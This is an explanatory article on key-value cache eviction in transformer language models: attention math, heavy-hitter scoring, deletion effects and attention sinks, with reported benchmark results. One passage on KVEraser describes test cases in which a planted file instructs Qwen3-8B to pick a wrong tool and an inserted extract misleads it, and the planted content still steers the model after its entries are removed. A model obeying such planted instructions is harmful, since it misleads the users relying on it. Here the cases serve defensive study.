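# Key-value cache eviction and compression as evidence of which stored tokens transformers use

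## What a key-value cache stores, and what removing entries can show

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, stores intermediate results in a key-value cache while it generates text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. For every token so far, the cache holds two vectors (lists of numbers), a key and a value, in each layer of the network, and the model can read all of them at every step. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each new token. The memory the cache uses grows in proportion to the length of the text. In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) measured a full cache at 256 MiB for 2,048 tokens and 1,964 MiB for 15,715 tokens, or about an eighth of a mebibyte per token.

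Engineers have therefore built methods that delete most of the cache, or skip most of it at each step, often with little change in benchmark scores. Sometimes this is because the model was using only a few of the tokens it had stored, but a score alone can't establish that. "Use" has several meanings, and most of them concern what happens inside the model, which a benchmark does not measure.

### How attention reads the cache

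A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which receives one vector per token, updates it and passes it on. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and it runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to determine how much of each token's value enters the result.

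Write q for the current query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i, and d for the number of components in a key. The attention weight on token i is

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

and the output of the head is the weighted sum of the values:

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The product q·kᵢ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1, so one weight can fall only if others rise. The layer multiplies each head's output by another matrix and adds the results to the token's vector. The next layer computes its own queries, keys and values from that vector.

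A transformer reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens, but not their queries. According to *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a stored key-value pair may contribute to the attention output at every later step. An entry is one such pair, for one token in one head of one layer. In most current open models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, and each shared set belongs to a key-value head. A model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer stores 256 entries for a single token. A method can therefore delete nine-tenths of all entries while keeping at least one entry for every token, so a report that "90 percent of the cache" was unnecessary need not mean that 90 percent of the text was.

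*MomentKV* (2026) follows the usual division of generation into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces one token per step, and each step adds one entry to every key-value head.

### Eviction, selection, merging and quantization

Eviction permanently deletes an entry from the cache. *Make Each Token Count* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a marker for each entry that is 1 while the entry is in the cache and 0 afterwards, and that can never return to 1. The number of entries a method may keep is its budget. Ideally, the kept entries would produce the attention output closest to that of the full cache, the comparison run in which nothing is evicted. Finding that set at every step is computationally infeasible, so methods rank entries by a rule of thumb. A common rule is to keep "heavy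 hitters", the tokens that have accumulated the most attention. Most methods also keep the first few tokens, which act as "attention sinks" and draw much attention whatever their content.

Selection keeps every entry in memory and chooses at each step which ones to read. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Attention* that, in practice, eviction limits memory use but risks permanent loss of information, while under selection the cache keeps growing with the text.

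Reading only some entries at each step and evicting entries permanently also answer different questions about use. If a model does well while reading 5 percent of its entries per step, each step needs few entries, but these may change from step to step, so the model may use a large part of the text over a long answer. Good results under eviction support a stronger claim, that one shrinking set of entries was enough for everything that followed. Bad results under eviction are harder to interpret. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* that the method has to choose entries before the later queries exist. A low score may therefore reflect a poor guess about which entries those queries would need, and a small sufficient set may still have existed.

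Two other families of methods save memory without determining which tokens the model needs. Quantization stores the same entries with fewer bits per number, which *SelKV* (2026) describes as reducing precision without changing the token count. If a model works well with coarsely rounded keys and values, this shows only that it did not need full precision. Merging combines similar entries into a shared one. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) treats it as an alternative to discarding tokens outright. Part of each token's content passes into the merged entry, so good results do not show that the model could have done without that content. Eviction is the harshest test of the three. *BellowsKV* (2026) identifies it as the only form of compression whose damage no later step can undo.

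### What deleting one entry does to a head

For a single head at a single step, one can calculate the effect of a deletion exactly. Call the sum in the denominator of the attention formula Z. Deleting entry i takes its term out of that sum and leaves Z(1 − aᵢ). The query and the other keys have not changed, so every other weight grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − aᵢ). The new output is the old one without the contribution of entry i, scaled up by that factor:

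new o = (o − aᵢvᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

Subtracting the old output gives the deletion formula:

new o − o = aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ) × (o − vᵢ)

In *CAOTE*, Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) derive the size of this change and propose it as a score for choosing which entries to evict. Go and Park prove the signed version given here. Bilal and colleagues subtract the new output from the old, so their sign is reversed.

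The formula has two factors, and attention appears directly only in the left one. The right one is the distance between the entry's value and the head's output before the removal. Removing an entry whose value equals that output has no effect at that step, however much attention the entry received.

For example, suppose a head has four entries and each value is a single number. The full output, the sum of each attention weight times its value, is 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.80.

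| Entry | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | +1.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.43 |

A method that ranks entries by attention weight would evict entry 4 first, but deleting entry 4 changes the output more than six times as much as deleting entry 2, which has five times the weight of entry 4. Deleting entry 1 changes the output most, even though its value is zero and it adds nothing to the sum. This is because its weight of 0.60 is redistributed among the other three entries, multiplying each of their weights by 2.5.

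Attention and value size also disagree in real models. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) compared the attention that tokens receive with the size of their values after the head's output matrix, and found that tokens score differently on the two measures. The test used Mistral-7B, an open model of seven billion parameters. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) proposed multiplying attention by the size of the value. This product can mislead, as it does for entry 1 in the table, where it is zero. The 2024 paper notes that its score could also discard attention sinks by accident, because their values are very small.

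The formula is exact only for a single deletion, one query and one query head. The effects of several deletions do not simply add, and evicting an entry from a shared key-value head disturbs all the query heads that read it. Go and Park add up the sizes of these separate disturbances, which gives an upper bound on their joint effect. In practice, the choice of query may matter more than the exactness of the calculation. Bilal and colleagues let Mistral-7B write a short trial continuation and scored entries with the queries from that continuation instead of those from the end of the prompt. With a budget of 128 entries, the average on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents, rose from 35.87 to 39.81. Scoring by deletion effect contributed only a minor refinement.

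### Four claims about a stored token

Saying that a model "uses" a stored token can mean that the token's entries hold some piece of information, that they receive attention, that removing them changes the output, or that they belong to a set of entries that is enough for the task. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Researchers usually test whether a vector holds information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a toy case in which a perfect probe misleads. A network adds three numbers using three hidden units. One unit contains the sum of the first two numbers, another contains the third number, and a probe reads both without error. But the output depends only on the remaining unit, which computes the full sum by itself. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports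 the opposite case in image models that count objects. Replacing certain tokens in the middle layers flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

Many eviction methods rely on attention weights, partly because they are easy to record. The worked example shows how much these weights can differ from the effect of removing an entry.

Causal use is the change in the model's output when we remove an entry and keep everything else fixed. Of the four senses of "use", it is the closest to the everyday meaning. However, the deletion formula describes only the output of a head, and later layers may amplify or cancel a change there before it reaches the answer. A large change also doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed the entry's content. In the example, deleting entry 1 badly damages the output even though the entry has no content, because its weight is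 redistributed to the other entries.

Eviction benchmarks bear on the last of the four claims, that the kept entries suffice. *GraphKV* (2025) defines the aim of eviction as keeping the score with the reduced cache approximately equal to the score with the full cache, for a given dataset and performance measure. An unchanged score establishes only that equality, for the dataset and measure used.

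A different dataset may require details that the first did not, so the share of the cache a model needs can change with the test. Go and Park's method kept 95.9 percent of the full-cache accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongBench with 1.5 percent of the cache. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes much retrieval from long texts, the same method and model needed 10 percent of the cache, almost seven times as much, to keep 95.7 percent. These budgets are also spread unevenly across key-value heads. The method keeps most of the context in a few heads and removes most entries from the others, so most of the text remains available in those few heads.

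The choice of measure matters because average accuracy can miss changes that eviction causes. A model can become less certain of an answer, or reach it by another route, and score the same. Gains on some questions can also offset losses on others, leaving the average equal to that of the full cache. Bui and colleagues argue that the full cache is not always the best reference, since irrelevant tokens take attention away from relevant ones and removing them can improve an answer.

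Even a fair and broad test of which entries suffice doesn't fully show what the intact model does, because entries can be redundant, meaning that more than one holds the same information. Suppose a head has two identical entries, each with weight 0.45 and value 1, and a third with weight 0.10 and value 0. Its output is 0.90. Deleting one of the identical entries lowers the output only to 0.82, because most of the lost weight goes to the other copy, while deleting both lowers it to 0. Removing entries one at a time would therefore make both tokens seem unimportant, although together they supply the intact head's entire output. Wang and colleagues find redundancy on a larger scale in the long worked solutions that reasoning models write, where the text restates information that is still needed and each head holds its own copy.

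Work on removing whole components of a model has met the same difficulty. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one layer of attention heads is removed, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that removal alone therefore cannot show whether a component is irrelevant or is important and compensated for. The interpretation of these findings is disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes at least some of the apparent repair to components that already oppose each other in the intact model, which would not require any new component to become active. This dispute matters little for interpreting eviction results, because on both accounts removing a component can have a small effect even if it was contributing substantially beforehand.

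### Evicting a token and deleting it from the text

One more source of redundancy comes from the order of events. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend on that token and its position. From the second layer on, they depend on a vector to which attention has already added material from earlier tokens. By the end of prefill every token in the prompt has had the chance to read everything before it, layer after layer, and the entries of later tokens may carry content that began elsewhere. Evicting a token at that point removes its own entries. It does not take back what later tokens have read from them. (Entries of earlier tokens pose no such problem, because in these models information flows only forward through the text.)

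Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, provide the clearest measurements of how a passage can still influence a model after its entries are removed. They wanted to make a model behave as though it had never seen a certain passage. Running prefill again on everything after the passage achieves this exactly. To use less computation, they instead removed the passage's entries and moved the later entries up to close the gap, leaving them otherwise unchanged. In one test, the passage was a planted file containing an instruction for the model, Qwen3-8B, to pick a particular wrong tool for its task. After the removal, the model failed in 72 of 100 cases, and in about 53 it picked the tool named in the deleted file. In another test, the passage was a misleading extract inserted into documents, and the model was asked questions that it had answered correctly without the extract. After the removal,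 it still gave 329 wrong answers, of which 51.1 percent relied on the extract. The model could no longer read the extract's own entries, so the extract's influence must have come through the entries of later tokens.

When Li and colleagues recomputed 15 percent of the later entries, starting directly after the extract, the number of wrong answers fell from 329 to 165. When they instead recomputed the same share at the end of the text, next to the question, it fell only to 325. The entries just after a passage seem to hold much of its content, though recomputing them may also repair other damage at the cut.

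The most dramatic results from Li and colleagues are better evidence that removing entries disrupts the cache than that deleted information survives in it. They come from a needle test, in which the answer is one short detail in a long text. The text contained two numbers under the same label, and the model was supposed to report only the later one after the earlier one was deleted. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored perfectly at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens after a new prefill, but only between 0.00 and 0.03 when the entries were removed from the cache instead. When Li and colleagues inspected Qwen3-8B's failures on this test, they found mostly the correct number accompanied by irrelevant ones, and seldom the deleted one. Removing the entries also shifted the positions of all later entries.

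*Memory as a cache* (2026) makes the same distinction when it compares its own deletion method with an ordinary transformer. It recomputes the transformer's later entries, because masking entries in place does not produce the state the model would have had without the text. Most eviction experiments do not recompute later entries, because saving memory does not require it. Their results therefore concern what the model must still read after eviction. If a model answers a question correctly without the entries for the sentence that contains the answer, it may have read that sentence during prefill and later retrieved the content from a neighbouring token's entries.

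The timing of eviction affects what removing entries can show. Goel and colleagues feed the prompt to the model in blocks of 128 tokens, and once the cache budget is full, they evict 128 entries after each block. Tokens in later blocks cannot attend to the evicted entries, so they cannot copy from them directly. This is closer to deleting text, but not equivalent, because tokens that followed an evicted token and were processed before the eviction could still attend to it.

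## Heavy hitters: keeping the tokens that have drawn most attention

An eviction method has to predict which entries later queries will need, and the simplest approach is to assume they will need the entries that earlier queries attended to most. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) built *H2O*, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, on this assumption, and called the most-attended tokens heavy hitters. Many later methods keep H2O's basic design and mainly change how it scores entries.

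### How H2O chooses what to evict

H2O keeps a score for every entry in a head. Whenever a new token's query reads the cache, H2O adds the attention weight each entry received to that entry's score. *DepthKV* (2026) writes the score of token j, after N tokens, as

sⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, for i from j + 1 to N

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the query of token i gives to token j.

A head with a budget of 2K entries reserves K places for the most recent tokens, whatever their scores, because recent words tend to be more closely related to the current one. The other K places go to heavy hitters. When generation adds a token, the oldest of the recent tokens loses its reserved place, and the head deletes the lowest-scoring entry that has no reserved place. Each head does this separately, so a token can lose its entry in one head and keep it in another.

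Zhang and colleagues' system starts evicting entries only after prefill, so the entries of later prompt tokens may still carry some of the deleted content.

An ideal score would also count attention from tokens not yet generated. Zhang and colleagues computed such a score, and at a budget of 20 percent it worked no better than the running sum. On their tasks, at least, past attention predicted future attention well enough to choose which tokens to keep.

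### Sparse attention and the masking test

Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that a small cache would be enough. The first was that attention is spread unevenly. They ran OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on Wikipedia text and treated an attention weight as negligible if it was below 1 percent of the largest weight at the same step. In almost every layer, more than 95 percent of the weights were negligible. They inferred that 5 percent of the cache is enough to produce the same token at each step, and that the cache might shrink up to twentyfold without loss of accuracy.

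Many negligible weights can add up to a large share of the total, which weakens the inference. Suppose one entry has a weight of 0.60 and 999 others share the remaining 0.40 equally. Each of the others has a weight of about 0.0004, below the cutoff of 0.006, so the measure counts 99.9 percent of the entries as negligible although they supply 40 percent of the total. The measure also covers only one step at a time, and the important 5 percent may change from step to step.

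The second reason was a removal test. The accumulated attention scores follow a power law, in which a few tokens have very large sums and most have small ones. When Zhang and colleagues masked the tokens with the largest sums, accuracy fell drastically. This is evidence of causal use, which attention weights alone cannot provide. It does not show that the model needed what those tokens contained, because masking them also redistributed their large weights to other tokens, which could have lowered accuracy by itself.

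### Results with a fifth of the cache

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX models on eight tasks, with budgets from 4 percent of the prompt's length upwards. The table gives accuracies for OPT-30B (30 billion parameters) at a budget of 20 percent. All four tasks in the table are multiple-choice, and the last column gives the expected score from random guessing.

| Task | Full cache | H2O | Recent tokens only | Guessing |
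|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.00 | 84.00 | 48.00 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 43.20 | 43.00 | 25.20 | 25 |
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 78.51 | 78.45 | 55.82 | 50 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 70.24 | 69.06 | 49.17 | 50 |

H2O stays within 1.2 points of the full cache on every task, while the model that keeps only recent tokens scores little better than chance. That baseline is weak because it deletes the first few tokens of the text, which usually act as attention sinks, so part of H2O's lead may come from keeping them. Zhang and colleagues also compared H2O with StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the latest ones. H2O did markedly better on summaries, where the important material can lie anywhere in the text.

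Both halves of the cache budget, heavy hitters and recent tokens, contributed to performance. On PiQA, OPT-30B scored 67.25 with heavy hitters alone and 78.45 with both. On Winogrande, it scored 47.36 with heavy hitters alone, slightly below its score with recent tokens alone and no better than guessing.

The multiple-choice tasks are weak evidence of how much of a text a model needs, because most of each prompt was dispensable. Each prompt contained five solved examples followed by the question. When Zhang and colleagues left out the examples and kept the full cache, accuracy fell from 80.09 to 78.89 on PiQA and from 71.51 to 70.00 on Winogrande, and the largest drop, on COPA, was 5 points. A method that evicts four-fifths of such a prompt can therefore lose nearly everything in the examples and still score well. When the prompts had at most one example and were 100 to 300 tokens long, some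 tasks needed a cache budget of 30 to 40 percent.

The summarization tasks are a better test because a summary draws on the whole document. H2O matched the full cache on these tasks with 20 percent of the cache for some LLaMA models, in cases where keeping only recent tokens failed even at 60 percent.

These results come from older models such as OPT, which was trained on sequences of only about 2,000 tokens. H2O has since done much worse on long documents. When Goel and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a budget of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 16.89 on LongBench, against 49.20 for the full cache. Their set-up is harder because it evicts entries while the model is still reading the prompt.

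### Why a running sum favours early tokens

A token at the start of a text has more steps in which to collect attention than a token near the end, and in the early steps it shares that attention with few other tokens. In an artificial head that always spreads its attention evenly, the first token has a score of 6.49 after 1,000 tokens, the 500th has 0.69 and the 900th has 0.11. The first token's score is about 60 times the 900th's, although by construction neither matters more than the other.

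Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They tried replacing the sum with an average over the steps at which a token could receive attention, but performance got worse. Averaging would also have left some of the bias in place. In the artificial head, the first token still averages about six times as much attention as the 900th, because it was present at the early steps, when few tokens shared the attention.

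Half of the budget is reserved for recent tokens, which protects new tokens for a while. After that, their attention totals are ranked against those of older tokens, which have been accumulating over the whole text. *G-KV* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rule can therefore overlook tokens near the end of a long sequence.

*KV-Cache Eviction as an Online Caching Problem* (Avdimetaj, 2026) analyses the worst case using the competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio between a rule's penalty and that of an ideal rule that knows the future. This ratio has no upper limit for a rule that uses accumulated attention alone. The proof uses decoy tokens that collect a great deal of attention early and none afterwards, and a "sleeper" token that starts to draw attention only later. The rule keeps the decoys and repeatedly incurs a penalty for the missing sleeper.

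Rules based on recency have only a loose guarantee. They can do up to k times as badly as the ideal rule, where k is the number of entries the cache can hold, and the proof assumes that the system can recompute evicted entries when needed. For permanent eviction, Avdimetaj proves a different bound for rules that combine recent tokens with heavy hitters. If important tokens stay important, the extra attention such a rule loses at each step is at most the total weight of the lightly attended tokens. The paper, which is self-published, shows that accumulated attention can fail, but it has no experiments to show how often this happens with real text.

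### Whether important tokens stay important

H2O also relies on the assumption behind that last bound. *Scissorhands* (2023) made it explicit as the "persistence of importance", the hypothesis that tokens that have mattered will keep mattering. Avdimetaj reports that the method based on this hypothesis reduced cache memory by a factor of up to five.

*Scissorhands* analyses a one-layer, one-head transformer to explain why important tokens might stay important. The head's output passes through a small network and becomes the next token's vector, from which the head computes its next query. A token with a large attention weight therefore helps shape the next query, which may then favour that token again. This feedback is less direct in a real language model, which generates one token from its vocabulary and feeds only that token back into its first layer.

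Liao and colleagues tested whether the same tokens keep drawing the most attention in a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition. The researchers divided the last 512 tokens of each solution into four windows and listed the earlier tokens that drew the most attention from each window. The last window's list only partly matched the lists from the windows before it, and the match got worse as the lists got shorter. The researchers describe attention to a token as intermittent, meaning that it can lapse and then return.

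They also found that when each list held 55 percent of the tokens, the three earlier lists together contained almost 95 percent of the last one. They take this as a sign that a token which draws much attention now has probably done so before. But three unrelated lists of that length would together cover about 91 percent of a fourth by chance (1 − 0.45³), so the figure adds little support for this conclusion.

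The method that Liao and colleagues built on these findings gives better support. It lets an entry's score fade slowly instead of discarding the score after each window. In one version, the new score is either the entry's current attention relative to the highest in its head or 0.8 times its previous score, whichever is larger. With a budget of 512 tokens, adding these fading scores to existing methods improved their results by 5 to 20 percent. Attention from earlier windows was therefore informative, even for tokens that received little attention in the latest window. The findings are stronger evidence against judging tokens by a single short window than against persistence over a longer stretch.

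Persistence can also break down for short periods that an average hides. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference*, had Llama-3.1-8B summarize government reports and scored each cache entry by its attention weight times the size of its value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. They kept the half of the cache that scored highest for a single query near the end of the prompt, then measured that half's share of the full cache's total score at each step of the summary. The share averaged 0.92, but it fell to 0.34 at the worst step and was below 0.5 in 89 cases.

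Averaging the scores from 32 queries, as many methods do, hardly helped. The worst share was 0.33, with 65 cases below 0.5. An entry that matters to only one of the 32 queries gets a low average, so the method evicts it.

Feng and colleagues therefore used the highest score an entry received from any of the 32 queries. They also raised every score below the head's average to that average, reasoning that 32 queries are too few to show that an entry is safe to delete. The size of the value decides which of these raised entries stay. The worst share rose to 0.61, and no case fell below 0.5. On six datasets covering different kinds of task, the worst share ranged from 0.28 to 0.47 with averaging and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the new rule.

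The change also improved the answers. At a budget of 20 percent, the method lost 4.8 percent of the full cache's quality across 18 datasets, compared with 11.1 percent for the best earlier method. The improvement matters most for tasks that depend on one distant detail. If the model needs a date from page 3 at only one step, a method that preserves nearly all the attention at every other step can still produce the wrong date.

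### Adding the values to the score

Other methods still use attention weights but adjust them for what each entry contributes. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* observes that the early eviction papers all relied on attention alone, although researchers had widely questioned it as a measure of importance in earlier language models. The paper proposes VATP, which scores each entry by multiplying its attention by the size of its value vector. *SelKV* adopts the same idea.

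In Mistral-7B, *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* found that the sizes of the projected values vary much more widely than the attention weights, and that the range of these sizes grows in deeper layers. If tokens are ranked by the product of the two, the values may therefore have more influence on the ranking in those layers.

Goel and colleagues' method, CAOTE, uses the size of the change given by the deletion formula. It can correct any existing score once the scores in a head add up to 1, so they tried it on H2O, on TOVA, which ranks entries by their attention weight for the latest query, and on SnapKV, which ranks them by attention from the last stretch of the prompt. The table shows the LongBench averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The full cache scores 49.20.

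| Method | Original score | With CAOTE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 26.37 | 40.42 | 14.05 |
| TOVA | 41.49 | 42.24 | 0.75 |
| SnapKV | 45.18 | 45.34 | 0.16 |

CAOTE greatly improves H2O and barely changes the other two, so the values seem to matter most when the original ranking is poor. The exact form of the correction matters less. A version that needs less computation replaces the head's output in the formula with the plain average of the stored values. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, this version raised H2O's score to 34.07 and SnapKV's to 40.73, compared with 33.31 and 40.05 for the exact formula.

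Even the corrected methods failed on some retrieval tasks. In one LongBench task, the model must identify which of many passages a summary describes. The full cache scored 99.5, but with the 2,048-token budget, SnapKV scored 51.5 and CAOTE raised that only to 53.

*Small Frequency Corrections Can Change What Survives KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports larger gains at moderate budgets with a method called TwinKV. With half the cache removed, TwinKV averaged 80.81 on RULER across four models, 4.86 points above the best competing method. With three-quarters removed, its lead on RULER fell to 0.06 points (63.55 against 63.49), but it still led by 2.93 points on LongBench. These comparisons show that TwinKV kept better entries than its competitors did, but they do not test whether attention weights predict importance. That would require comparing each token's weight with the effect of removing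 that token.

### How good the largest weights are when the query is known

Ranking entries by attention can go wrong because attention is a poor measure of what an entry contributes, or because later queries differ from earlier ones. Shi and Gu (2026), in *Trust the Mass*, separated these causes by first assuming the query is known. They asked how well a head can reproduce its full output at one step if it may read only a fixed number of entries.

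The error has a simple form, which extends the deletion formula to any number of entries:

error = total weight of the dropped entries × distance between the average dropped value and the average kept value

Both averages are weighted by attention. Keeping the largest weights makes the first factor as small as possible. Another choice can do better only if it brings the two averages close enough together to make up for dropping more weight. In the previous section's four-entry example, entry 4 has the smallest weight, but evicting entry 3 instead reduces the error by about 95 percent.

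Shi and Gu found that such opportunities are rare in real heads. No known method can find the best set efficiently in every case, so they exhaustively searched a limited pool of candidates for 220,656 queries from eight models, at each of four budgets from 4 to 32 entries. The pool contained the entries with the largest weights and those that could cause the largest errors if dropped individually. The best set they found closed a median of only 2 to 5 percent of the gap between the output from keeping the largest weights and the full output. A better set could exist outside the pool, but a separate calculation over all entries showed that the median could not exceed 12 percent in the four main model families.

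The median varied by model, from zero for Qwen3-0.6B to 17.6 percent for OLMo-2-1B. Where keeping the entries with the largest weights was clearly not the best choice, a better set typically closed 20 to 25 percent of the gap. This happened more often when the dropped entries held much of the attention, because there was then more to gain from a different choice.

The eviction and selection rules in actual use do much worse than the best choice of entries Shi and Gu could find. With a budget of 8 entries, SnapKV, H2O, StreamingLLM and Quest, a selection method, had median errors 1.4 to 2.0 times that of the best choice. Keeping the entries with the largest attention weights came within 2 to 3 percent of the best in three of the four models. When one reduced cache had to serve every later query, the errors of TOVA, H2O and SnapKV were 1.4 to 4.2 times the best. Shi and Gu attribute almost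 all of the excess error to the rules mispredicting which entries would have the largest weights for the query that came.

This helps explain why the gains from CAOTE are uneven. TOVA already keeps the entries with the largest attention weights for the latest query, so correcting for the values improves little. H2O ranks entries by their attention weights summed over all past queries, and these sums may differ considerably from the weights at the next step.

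The result concerns errors in single heads, and Shi and Gu caution that a small error there does not guarantee good predictions from the whole model or correct answers to questions. They also measured next-token loss. With 8 entries, keeping the largest weights for each query raised the loss by 0.11 to 0.33 nats over the full cache. The loss was another 1.15 to 2.48 nats higher with SnapKV, H2O and StreamingLLM. An increase of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls, on average, to about 37 percent of its previous value.

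## Attention sinks: tokens that must be kept although their content hardly matters

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of H2O, a model that kept only its most recent tokens did little better than guessing. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) traced this kind of failure to the loss of the first few tokens of the text. The models they tested need the cache entries for those tokens, but one model predicted almost as well when newline characters replaced the original words.

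### Replacing the first four tokens with newlines

Xiao and colleagues wanted a model to run indefinitely on a stream of text with a cache of fixed size. With a sliding window, which keeps only the entries of the most recent tokens, the model's predictions become much worse once the first tokens of the text leave the cache. Their method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the entries of the first four tokens and applies the window to the rest.

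They measured the damage with perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text. At every position the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. If pₜ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and T is the number of predictions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

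The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B on one book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 5 when the cache included the first four tokens, and about 1 in 5,000 when it didn't.

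Xiao and colleagues considered two explanations. The meaning of the opening words might be crucial, or the model might have learned to rely on whatever stands at the start. The test with newlines rules out the first. The newlines' entries contain nothing from the book, since its opening words are absent and information flows only forward through the text, yet they undo all but 0.20 of the rise in perplexity. The test doesn't show that arbitrary vectors would have worked as well, because the model computes keys and values for the newlines in the usual way, and a token at the start of a text may acquire properties that it would lack elsewhere.

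Losing the first tokens raised perplexity much less in other models. The next table gives perplexities on 400,000 tokens from a collection of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | Recent tokens only | With first token | With first 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
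| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens, but only Llama-2-7B needed more than one. They suspect that models use several tokens as attention sinks when their training texts do not all begin with the same token.

### Why evicting a sink does damage

Softmax makes the attention weights in a head add up to 1. For many queries, no earlier token is relevant to what the head does, and the best output would be close to zero. The simplest way to produce that output is to put most of the weight on an entry whose value is very small. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. It found that the apostrophe had the largest value in that head and the start token the smallest, so attending to the start token makes the head do almost nothing.

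Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head which concentrates its attention in this way needs a small value at the sink. Suppose the sink takes at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value in the head is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ. The length of the sink's value is then at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives 95 percent of the attention weight and the output is at most a tenth of V, the sink's value is at most 0.16 V.

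Deleting such an entry removes almost no content, but it changes all the other weights. If the sink has weight a and a value of zero, the deletion formula reduces to

new o = o / (1 − a)

The output keeps its direction but grows. With a = 0.9, it becomes ten times as large, so a head that added almost nothing now adds a strong mixture of irrelevant values, and this happens in many heads at once. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the lowest two.

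Fesser and colleagues tested the two parts of this explanation separately, though in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. At sinks with very small values, setting the value to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image. Blocking attention to the sink or giving it the value of an ordinary patch was much more disruptive, because either change removed the nearly empty entry that absorbed the attention weight.

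The clearest evidence from language models comes from a 160-million-parameter model that Xiao and colleagues trained from scratch. They put the same extra token, with a learned embedding, at the start of every training text. Because this token comes first, its cache entries are the same for every text and cannot hold information about any of them. Perplexity was 18.01 with that token and 1,023 recent ones in the cache, but 1,235 with recent tokens alone. Eviction can therefore damage a model's predictions without removing any information about the text.

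A head can also give a token a large attention weight without using its content. H2O's running sum of attention weights gives sinks very high scores, and keeping them is right, but for reasons that have little to do with their content.

Sinks can also occur after the first few positions. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker ones in the middle layers of models from 11 families, some lasting for only a few layers. A heavy hitter in the middle of a document may be one of these, or it may be a token whose content the model uses. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but researchers can do so by replacing the token's value while leaving its key in place, as Fesser and colleagues did.

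### Where the explanations of sinks disagree

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and sort the explanations for sinks by the question each answers, such as what makes sinks unavoidable, which numbers inside the network produce them, or what they do for the model. Many of the explanations are compatible, but researchers disagree about how far softmax is responsible, what a sink contributes, why the first token becomes one, and whether a transformer could do without sinks.

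The most common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Su and colleagues cite experiments that relaxed this rule. One added 1 to the denominator of the attention formula, so that a head's weights could all be small, and attention to the first token fell from 65 to 3.3 percent. Another gave each head a learned gate that can shrink its output directly, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Training also became more stable with the gate.

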